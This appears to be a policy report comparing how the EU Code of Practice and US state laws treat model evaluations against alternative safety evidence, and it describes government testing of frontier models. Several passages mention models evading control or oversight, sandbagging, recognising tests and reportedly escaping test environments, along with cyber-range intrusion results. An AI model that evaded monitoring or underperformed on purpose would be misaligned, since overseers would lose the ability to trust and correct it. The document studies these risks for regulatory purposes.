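The Code is least flexible about risk tiers, which developers must define in terms of capabilities. Measure 4.1 lets developers use different criteria for most risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks, which concern regulators most. Developers may add propensities, risk calculations and other metrics to the required capabilities, although the Future of Life Institute's plain-language *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) presents all of these as alternatives.

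This rule fits some risks better than others. Measuring ability makes sense for biological weapons, because someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards but still needs it to be capable. Loss of control depends much more on what the model is inclined to do. If researchers could show from a model's internal computations that it had no tendency to resist shutdown, the developer could use that finding to refine its tiers, but would still have to define them by the model's ability to evade control. It is hard to set an upper limit on that ability.

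A capability tier determines what the developer has to find out, but not how. Evidence from a model's internals that it lacked some dangerous knowledge would therefore be relevant to a tier. But Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations for each systemic risk, so in practice the developer would use the internal evidence alongside tests. Measurable tiers are also useful because, as CSET notes, criteria fixed in advance stop a developer from adjusting its tolerance for risk just before a release.

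Benchmark scores have an even more direct role in the lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which is either one that was on the market before the Code appeared or one that has completed the full assessment. For a given risk, the new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
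2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability. The Code allows a negligible margin of error and disregards minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

A qualifying model needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. This is the Code's clearest example of regulatory credit, in which a particular kind of evidence reduces a developer's other duties.

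Developers cannot earn this credit without the benchmarks, whatever other evidence they have. If a developer adds an exceptionally reliable safeguard to a new model that is also clearly better at general reasoning, the new model might be safer than the old one, but its higher score could disqualify it. Low scores alone are not enough either, because the third condition would exclude a model that the developer had reason to suspect of underperforming.

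### Provisions that leave room for other evidence

The Code defines "model evaluation" broadly, as any technique for assessing systemic risk that a developer can use at all stages of the assessment. The definition does not mention outputs or tests, so read literally it could include a mathematical proof or an analysis of a model's internal computations. But the surrounding provisions fit such methods poorly. Developers must draw out the model's abilities and submit random samples of inputs and outputs, which makes little sense for a proof. A developer could use the definition to argue that a proof counts as an evaluation, but would still have to do open-ended testing.

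The access rules favour mechanistic evidence more concretely. Test teams must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer, and gradients show how its results would change if its inputs or weights changed slightly. Researchers need both for much of their work on model internals. Outside evaluators get the same kind of access, subject to security measures. "As appropriate" leaves the developer some discretion, but evaluators can cite the Code when they ask to look inside the model.

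Measure 5.1 includes mathematical guarantees among its examples of safety mitigations, describing techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about the model's behaviour. The Code treats such a guarantee as a safeguard that the developer adds, and Appendix 3 requires developers to test whether safeguards work, including under attack. The more a developer's decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough these tests must be. A developer that relied heavily on a guarantee would therefore have to test it thoroughly, unless the AI Office accepted the proof itself as an evaluation.

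A recital on innovation leaves the most room for other methods. Recitals are introductory statements that guide interpretation but do not create duties. In this one, signatories recognise that a provider may be able to show equal or better safety outcomes "through alternative means that achieve greater efficiency". Such innovations should count as advancing the state of the art and deserve consideration for wider adoption. The recital does not exempt the provider from the usual method, and its reference to efficiency could exclude a proof that was stronger than testing but more expensive.

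Two less prominent passages make this opening more useful. The Code defines "appropriate" measures to include innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Under Measure 10.1, signatories that rely on an innovative process or measure to comply are to keep a record of why they chose it. The drafters evidently expected some signatories to meet parts of the Code in new ways.

Measure 6.2, which covers the protection of model weights, sets a firmer rule for security. It comes close to an equivalence clause, which lets a firm meet a duty by another method if the result is at least as good. A developer may depart from many of the listed security measures if its alternatives achieve the same objectives, but it must explain the substitution in its Model Report. Appendix 4 makes this possible by naming an objective for each measure. The rules on removable media, for example, are meant to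 reduce malware infection.

Measure 3.2 has no matching clause for evaluations. One explanation is that equivalence is harder to judge between two kinds of evidence about a model than between two defences against malware. For instance, a proof about one class of requests and a red-team campaign support different claims. But without such a clause, a developer who wants to replace a test must argue from definitions and recitals, while one who wants to replace a security measure can rely on an explicit rule.

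### The legal effect of signing the Code

Commentators differ on how much protection the Code gives. CSET writes that it offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Act reserves that phrase for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Recital 117, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, says that providers should be able to rely on codes to demonstrate compliance, but it attaches the presumption to a European harmonised standard that the AI Office has found suitable. Article 55(2) makes the same distinction.

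CSET's description therefore overstates the law, but it is close to the practical effect. In 2025 the Commission promised signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The distinction would matter more in a dispute, because a presumption would require the Commission to show why following the standard was not enough. The Code gives a signatory only a recognised way of making its own case.

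A future harmonised standard could also affect the choice of evidence. If it covers the evaluation duty by prescribing particular tests, those tests will have the strongest legal standing the Act provides.

Companies do not have to use the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes the parallel rule in Article 53(4), which requires the provider to demonstrate that its alternative is adequate. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Act sets high-level obligations that companies may meet by different technical means.

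Companies that do not sign the Code may choose how to comply with Article 55(1), but the article still requires evaluation and adversarial testing. CSET adds that the Code indicates the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from these companies. A non-signatory such as Meta can design its own process without the Code's tiers or its rules on outside evaluators, but that process must include tests.

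### A worked example: proving that a system refuses

Suppose a developer could prove that its system refuses every request in a defined class of biological-weapons requests. Nobody can do this for a frontier model today in a way that covers what attackers might ask, but the example shows how much a strong alternative to evaluations would count under the rules.

The proof needs a precise definition of the class, *R*, which could be every text up to a certain length that meets a set of formal conditions. The probability of a harmful answer is zero for requests in *R* and some unknown rate *q* for harmful requests outside it. If a share *s* of attackers' requests falls outside *R*, the overall failure rate is *s* × *q*.

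If *s* were 5% and *q* were 2%, for example, one harmful request in a thousand would succeed. But once attackers learn that requests in *R* always fail, they will rephrase their requests to fall outside *R*. As *s* approaches 100%, the share of harmful requests that succeed approaches 2%, even if the proof is sound. The developer can estimate *q* only with further evidence, which today would mostly come from tests.

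The proof also concerns refusal, while the Code defines its tiers by what a model can do. A model that always refuses to explain how to enhance a pathogen may still be capable of explaining it. If someone stole the weights and retrained the model to stop refusing, the proof would no longer apply. The developer therefore has to measure what the model could do without its safeguards.

| Duty for a signatory | What the proof would contribute | What would remain |
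|---|---|---|
| Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | A strong safeguard for requests in *R*, of a kind the Code lists | Safeguards for other requests and for modified copies |
| Tests of mitigations (Appendix 3.3) | Possibly a substitute for test prompts within *R* | Attacks outside *R*, and checks that the running system matches the one in the proof |
| Capability tier (Measure 4.1) | Nothing, since refusal does not show inability | Tests of biological ability with safeguards removed |
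| Open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) | Nothing | The full duty |
| Outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | No exemption | The full duty, unless one of the two exceptions applies |
| Justification for release (Measure 7.2) | Strong support on one route to one risk | An argument covering every other route and risk |
| Weight security and incident reporting | Nothing | The full duties |

The proof would not fully meet any of these duties. It would help most with choosing safeguards and justifying release. It would not help with the other three specified risks, and would help little with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

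Most of the remaining tests would address questions that the proof leaves open, such as what the unprotected model can do and how the system handles requests outside *R*. A careful regulator with no attachment to testing would also want those answers, so requiring these tests would not show that the EU had locked in an inferior method. The requirement to test the safeguard itself is a better argument for lock-in. If the AI Office accepted that the proof was sound and covered the running system, but still insisted on thousands of test prompts from within *R*, those tests would create work without adding evidence. The Code's wording allows the office to avoid this result, but does not oblige it to.

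A proof that no version of the model, even after retraining, could supply the missing steps for a biological weapon would achieve more, because it would bear directly on the capability tier. The developer could then argue that its most demanding ability tests were unnecessary for that risk. It would still have to do some open-ended testing under the Code and adversarial testing under the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

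The Commission gained full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission had used its information powers by the end of August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the first requests must have been sent before Borak's report. The Mondaq article describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent external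 evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. On that account, the number of companies questioned about safety is not public.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, relaying a report by the news outlet Euractiv, adds that the Commission asked about the access companies give to outside evaluators. This was among the first known questions about evaluation.

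Neither the requests nor the companies' replies are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has offered evidence other than tests. They may still be unable to tell if the AI Office begins to accept such evidence, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, a limit that CSET criticises. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its first tool of choice. In a dialogue, a developer can ask informally whether a new method would be acceptable, but an agreement reached there would not necessarily help other developers.

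The official text in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model after consulting the AI Board. The office can do this if the information a company supplies is insufficient to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

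The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and may inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

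These powers extend well beyond behavioural testing. With the weights and the ability to alter the system's state, an expert could look for signs that a model recognises tests, or change its internal signals and observe how its behaviour changes. The regulation calls this work "evaluation", using the word more broadly than most company policies do. The access must suit the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed the weights. However, the rules do not favour one method over another.

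Whether the office will use these powers depends partly on its staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people there work on AI safety. The Code's chairs had recommended a safety unit of 100. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford as its lead scientific adviser. Abate works on formal verification, so the office has at least one senior adviser who can judge a proof.

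The Commission is also expanding its own testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments to examine advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The report linked the information requests to incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. The secure environments would make the Commission less dependent on companies' own results, but they could also deepen its commitment to testing if it built them only for behavioural work.

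As of 11 October 2026, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The outlet stresses that the requests do not establish any violation. It also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, referred to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take. Such guidance could improve the tests, but it would also add detail to evaluation, which is already the method specified in the most detail.

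### Revising the Code

The Commission can change the Code more easily than the legislature can change the Act. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue ongoing guidance as the technology develops. A two-year cycle would put the first review in mid-2027. In October 2026, Arab 48 still described the July 2025 text as the tool companies use to show compliance.

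A revised Code could include an equivalence clause for evaluations, modelled on the one for security, and could extend the lighter regime to models whose developers had established their safety by other means. Removing the duty to evaluate and attack the model would require amending the Act itself, which is harder but possible. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026 with a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

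## Developer-defined tests in California, New York and Illinois law

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but it does not require them to evaluate a model. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), refers to "assessments" and lets developers decide what these consist of. It does not use the word "test" in any of the developers' duties.

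Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

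### The framework and the system card

A large developer's plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework", must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Four of them determine most of the evidence it will produce:

1. how it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses models against them
2. how it applies safeguards based on the results
3. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
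4. how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law specifies no standards or methods but holds a company to whatever that company has written. Singer was a lead writer of the state-commissioned report on which the law draws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, is more critical, arguing that a company could lawfully write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The law's wording supports this reading, since it requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the company would have to admit this publicly.

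When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took under its framework. A developer can include all this in a system card, the document that companies already publish with a new model to report test results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, for example, gives the company's judgement on whether each model reached its "High" thresholds. Developers could add a proof or an analysis of the model's internals to the same card.

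### Why the framework duty favours capability tests

SB 53 favours evaluations mainly because its thresholds concern capabilities. A developer has to judge what its model can do, and testing is the most direct way to find out. Even strong evidence that a model has no inclination to cause harm would not show what it can do. The framework also bases safeguards on the results of these assessments, so a developer needs evidence about capability before any other kind.

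An exception in the definition of catastrophic risk has a similar effect. It lets developers disregard risks from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. To rely on it, a developer would have to compare its model's outputs with public sources, which is a behavioural method.

The rules on internal use give developers more choice of method. A framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law does not tie this requirement to a capability threshold. A developer could meet it with a control argument, supported by test attacks on its own monitoring systems like those a METR staff member carried out at Anthropic.

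An earlier draft of the bill required developers to describe their "testing procedures" for catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July. The committee proposed adding capability thresholds, which were already common in company policies. The enacted law includes the thresholds but refers to assessments instead of testing procedures. Its wording is therefore more neutral about method, but the thresholds make tests the obvious choice.

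The committee's analysis also quotes the expert working group behind the bill, which wanted transparency about the safety cases developers use to justify their decisions. The enacted law does not mention safety cases. A developer may publish one, but a list of thresholds and test results would meet the same duty.

### The cost of changing methods

A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. The civil penalties in section 22757.15, which Seth and Sankarapu overlooked, apply if it breaks that framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or does not report a serious incident. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, since it is 0.2% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold.

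Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a human uplift study before releasing any model with stronger biological abilities. Its researchers then find a more reliable way to measure the same abilities from the model's internal computations. If the developer skips the study, it violates its framework, however good the new evidence is. The attorney general would need to show only that the developer promised the study and did not run it.

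The developer can avoid this by amending its framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the new commitment need not be as strong as the old one. The developer would therefore face few legal obstacles to replacing the uplift study with the new method, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code would still have to run evaluations.

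Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can abandon a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, even if the public becomes less safe. But this freedom also makes it easy to adopt better evidence. SB 53 treats a developer that replaces a test with a stronger method the same as one that drops the test to save money. An equivalence clause would distinguish the two by requiring the developer to show that the replacement is at least as good as the original test.

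The rule against materially false or misleading statements is a limited safeguard. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so a developer could break it by claiming without grounds that a new method was as reliable as the old one. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could probably defend relying on a familiar test more easily than relying on a method nobody else uses, which gives testing a small advantage.

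Penalties also give developers a reason to write in general terms. A promise to carry out "appropriate assessments of biological capability" is hard to break and lets the developer change methods and use any kind of evidence. The public would learn much more from a promise to run a particular study with a stated number of participants, but the developer could more easily break it. Vaguer wording therefore reduces the transparency that the law is meant to provide.

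SB 53 thus makes capability tests the default but does little to make developers keep using them. The law also refers to common practice when it requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", but it does not directly require the developer to follow any particular one.

### SB 1047 and responsibility for outcomes

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers responsible for the risk itself. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable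 efforts to install safeguards. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Under that prohibition, a developer that had run the tests it promised might still have broken the law by releasing a model if the tests had missed a serious danger. Developers would therefore have had a stronger reason than under SB 53 to look for evidence that tests could not provide. The penalties could also have been larger. A first offence carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million, and later offences carried up to 30%.

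The bill might still have left testing dominant. A court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable might have looked at what other developers did, which was mostly testing. A new state board would have issued guidance and set standards for the third-party auditors who checked compliance, and those standards could have favoured tests or allowed alternatives.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill's focus on the largest models could create a false sense of security, and that it did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the kind of evidence the bill required, and he wanted regulation to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the successor law left out, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the annual independent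 audits. Lawmakers had tried to restore audits in SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but Singer and Phillips-Robins report that the provision was removed before the bill passed.

### New York's move towards the Californian model

New York began with a law closer to SB 1047. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but an amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

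The replacement is much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold. The replacement also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois share one core template. New York's statement of purpose repeats, almost word for word, California's sentence about developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The California template does not ban releasing unreasonably risky models.

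The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require an outside audit of a developer's framework, its methods or the safety of its models.

New York differs from California in who can set the details of the law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the definitions of the models and companies covered, and the legislature has to adopt them. If the New York office's authority extends to the contents of frameworks, it could recognise another form of evidence without new legislation. It could also require particular tests, which would remove some of the freedom that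 California's law gives developers.

### Illinois and the annual compliance audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that covers risk assessment, safeguards, third-party evaluations and internal use, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). The main addition to the shared template is an independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as an annual audit of the developer's compliance. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

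According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to public bodies, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, must have no financial interest in the developer, and produces a report that the developer publishes in redacted form. This matches the law firms' description of a compliance audit. By this account, Illinois does not prescribe a fixed method or a safe outcome for the auditor to check. An auditor would verify that a developer ran the biological tests it had promised, but would not have to decide whether those tests were good enough. If the framework promised a mathematical proof instead, the auditor would check for the proof.

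An annual audit would still change developers' incentives. Under SB 53, a developer might depart from its framework without anyone ever finding out, but an auditor who examined the records each year would probably notice. Developers would have more reason to amend their frameworks before changing methods. They might also prefer promises that are easy to document. Tests produce dates, scores and logs that a general auditor can check, while an argument based on a model's internal computations requires an auditor who understands the technique. The audit could therefore encourage developers to rely on tests, even though it leaves the choice of method to them.

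### California's rules for auditors and verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on outside assessment of AI. AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 creates an official status for organisations that assess the systems' risks. Neither law requires developers to hire these auditors or organisations.

The enacted text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. For a developer covered by SB 53, these would include the procedures for following its framework. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may conduct such audits. Their reports must cover whether the company followed the internal safety standards and protocols within the audit's scope.

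AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system, to the extent that such standards exist. Auditors have more freedom where there are none, but a future standard for capability tests could make testing the expected method. An auditor must also file its operating procedure with the state, including the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of its methods. Few company frameworks contain a comparable commitment to justify their tests.

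Each audit report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. If seeing only a model's outputs prevented auditors from assessing something within the audit's scope, the auditors would have to record that gap. This could expose the limits of behavioural evidence, although the law requires auditors to give the report only to the company they audited. Licensed accountants and accounting firms can meet many of the requirements by following their own professional standards. They have long experience of checking a company's conduct against stated criteria, but judging whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability is a different skill.

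GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of SB 813, which creates "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an organisation must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Its application must set out the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. It could therefore propose to examine a model's internals or verify a proof, and it need not audit legal compliance. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for approving these organisations, and must review the criteria regularly as technology and best practices change.

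Earlier versions would have given developers much more in return. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a bill that would have given developers of certified models civil immunity for harms the models caused. A later version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The enacted law includes neither provision, and in a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive.

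This provision gives only a small amount of regulatory credit, and only if the audit followed an identified standard. The agency must consider existing standards and best practices when it develops its criteria, and established methods are more likely to appear in them. A verifier could win approval with an unusual method and still do work that does not qualify under this provision.

| Law | What an outside auditor or verifier checks | What determines the method |
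|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No mandatory check | The developer's framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | No mandatory check | The developer's framework, subject to any state rules |
| SB 315, Illinois | The developer's compliance, by Carahsoft's account with its own framework | The developer's framework |
| AB 1405, California | Controls needed to comply with state law, if a company commissions an audit | Industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
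| SB 813, California | The risks posed by the system, if a company commissions an assessment | The verifier's proposal, subject to state approval |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Compliance with the bill, which included a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Auditing standards from a state board |

SB 813 allows the most scope for other evidence, because the verifier can propose its own methods and does not have to start from a developer's existing promises. But it also gives developers the least reason to use such evidence, since participation is voluntary and the legal benefit is slight. Illinois's audit, by contrast, will create steady demand for verification, but mostly of whatever the developer has already chosen to do. A developer there could use a new method by writing it into the framework and having an auditor confirm that it followed through.

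### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

An enforcement case over a framework would focus on the developer's promises. California's attorney general could show that a company had omitted an assessment it promised, but SB 53 sets no minimum quality for assessments, so a company that kept a weak promise would comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a violation.

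California will begin publishing separate yearly summaries of serious incidents and whistleblower reports in January 2027. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may not show whether a dispute concerned the choice of evidence. The New York and Illinois laws also take effect that month.

Federal law could override, or pre-empt, all of these rules. SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation away from the states. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. Illinois and California passed their new laws in 2026. Newsom and major AI companies have called for national standards, but MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled on 10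 September 2026.

SB 53 also lets developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own, if California's Office of Emergency Services has recognised a federal law, regulation or guidance document with substantially equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. A developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal rules violates the state law. This works as an equivalence clause for incident reports, but it doesn't cover the evidence that a model is safe.

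A federal law modelled on SB 53 would let developers keep choosing their methods, but one that prescribed particular tests could end that choice nationwide. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that Congress can take years to update a law even when everyone agrees on the change, and could "lock in a standard that cannot keep up". It wants a federal agency to be able to revise what frameworks must contain, set formal standards and enforce them. Such an agency could update the accepted evidence faster than Congress could, but its standards would restrict developers more than the state laws do now.

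## Government testing of frontier models

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, though neither country has a national law requiring developers to submit models for testing. The UK body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's technology department. The US body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

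### From the agreement to the release decision

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to give it access. NIST (2024) announced the first American agreements in August of that year. Under them, Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These also cover assessments after deployment and targeted security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. An institute does not need an agreement if the developer has published the model's weights. For example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026.

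The agreement determines how much access the testers have to the model. At a minimum, they can send prompts and read the answers. They can learn more from a version without safety training, from details of the filters around the model, or from the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who share non-public information with outside assessors usually do so through "bespoke contracts" whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments.

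The testers then run question sets, agent tasks and red-teaming exercises, mostly to assess cyber, biological and chemical risks. They report what they find to the developer, which decides whether to add safeguards and whether to release the model.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

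AISI also tested models on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

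Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. But three successes do show that the model can carry out such an attack. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI did not conclude that the model could break into a well-defended network. The model also failed to finish a second range, which simulated an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office network before reaching the control system, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

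Anthropic alone decided who could use the model. AISI could inform that decision but had no power to approve or block it. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 June that the company had limited access to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations.

### Resources

AISI is much larger than the American centre. It has more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI's is roughly $80 million.

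The American centre has also been unstable. Its director left within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. As of 8 November, the head of NIST was also acting director of the centre, which had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its public reports on AI systems had stopped. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

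### New names for the same task

Both institutes had "safety" in their names when they began in November 2023. The British government replaced it with "security" in February 2025 to emphasise risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. The British institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American change followed in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations" had operated under the guise of national security. The renamed centre was to promote innovation and guard against foreign threats, but its work still consisted largely of evaluations. In 2024 the institute was to develop "testing, evaluations and guidelines". The centre's duties in 2025, in a list reproduced by SSTI, included voluntary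 agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and help with voluntary standards.

The second American renaming changed even less. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies that the old one covers in federal law. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

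The institutes' international network has also replaced "safety" in its name with a description of its method. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments that disagreed about the purpose of these bodies have all kept evaluation as their main activity. This is good evidence that evaluation is the default, though it could also mean that testing is useful to governments with different aims.

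### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that expanded the role of frontier-model testing in national security. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

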